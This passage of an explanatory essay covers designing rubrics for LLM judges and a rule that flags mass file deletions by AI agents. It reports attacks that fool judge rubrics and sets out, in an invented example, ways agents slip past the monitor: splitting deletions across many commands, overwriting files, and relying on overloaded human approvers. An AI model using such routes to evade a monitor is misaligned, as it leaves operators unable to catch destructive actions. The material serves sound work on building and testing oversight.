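Roy and colleagues found a similar separation in rubrics for LLM judges. They measured how often an attacker could fool a rubric. In their method, one model writes an answer meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge scores the answer, and a verifier, without information about the attack or the score, decides whether it is a genuine success. In their example of a judge's error, a fluent answer promises a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. A judge using a criterion that asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may still give it a high score.

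Rewriting the criteria cut the share of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A team that tracked only agreement would have seen no improvement and might have rejected the new version.

To find a shared assumption, a builder needs someone who does not share it. One physician from another country may be more useful than ten from the same hospital, and an engineer who regularly runs software agents is a better critic of the file-counting rule than another fraud investigator. Including such people will lower the agreement score, which is a good reason not to select experts for how well they agree.

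### The methods applied to one rule

Suppose a company's server engineers want to catch accidental deletions by AI agents. Based on their experience with colleagues, they write a rule to flag any command that deletes more than 100 files unless a person has approved it. The rule and the findings below are invented.

1. The builder interviews two engineers separately about the last accidental deletion and the last large deletion they ignored. One mentions that the nightly backup saved them. The other never worries about the folder for temporary files.
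2. The engineers grade 59 random sessions by the company's agents, enough for a 95% chance of meeting anything that happens in one session in 20. In one session, an agent empties 300 files without deleting them, and the engineers add "overwrites" to the rule. They grade another 59 sessions to check that the new word does not cause false alarms.
3. The builder reads the wording for flaws and stops at "approved". Five LLM judges then split three to two on whether "tidy up this project" counts as approval for deleting 400 files. The engineers decide that it does not, and that a person must have seen the list of files.
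4. The builder changes one fact at a time and asks the engineers for new verdicts. Before each change, they had agreed with the rule.

| What had always held | What changes | Case | Rule | Engineers after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nightly backup exists | No backup | One command deletes 40 files | Pass | Flag |
| People delete a folder with one command | An agent uses 30 commands | Each command deletes 50 files | Pass | Flag |
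| Large deletions are rare and usually mistakes | Automatic tests clean up after themselves all day | One command deletes 2,000 temporary files | Flag | Pass |
| The person approving reads the list | That person gets 300 requests a day | An approved command deletes 5,000 files | Pass | Flag |
| A flag leads to a phone call | A flag stops the agent at once | An agent deletes 150 old copies midway through moving a database | Flag | Pass, because stopping midway would do more harm |
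| The servers are in one country | They are in another | One command deletes 500 project files | Flag | Flag |

5. The builder rewrites the rule: flag a task if the agents working on it delete or overwrite more than 100 files in total, or any file without a backup, unless the files are temporary or a person has approved the list.
6. Two of the problems need changes outside the rule. The company limits how many requests one person has to approve, and a flag now pauses the agent at the next safe point instead of stopping it at once.
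7. The builder saves every case in the table, together with the changed fact, and runs them all again whenever somebody edits the rule or replaces the judge. Reversing the rule in a few of these runs also checks that the judge is still reading it.
8. Once the rule is in use, an engineer reviews 299 random tasks, including those that the rule passed. If any kind of exception affected at least 1% of tasks, there was a 95% chance that the sample would include it, though the engineer still had to recognise it.

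The last check covers only the work the agents were doing at the time. If the company later lets them manage customers' files, the builder should repeat the fourth step with someone who has seen customers' backup arrangements, because the engineers may never have seen any.
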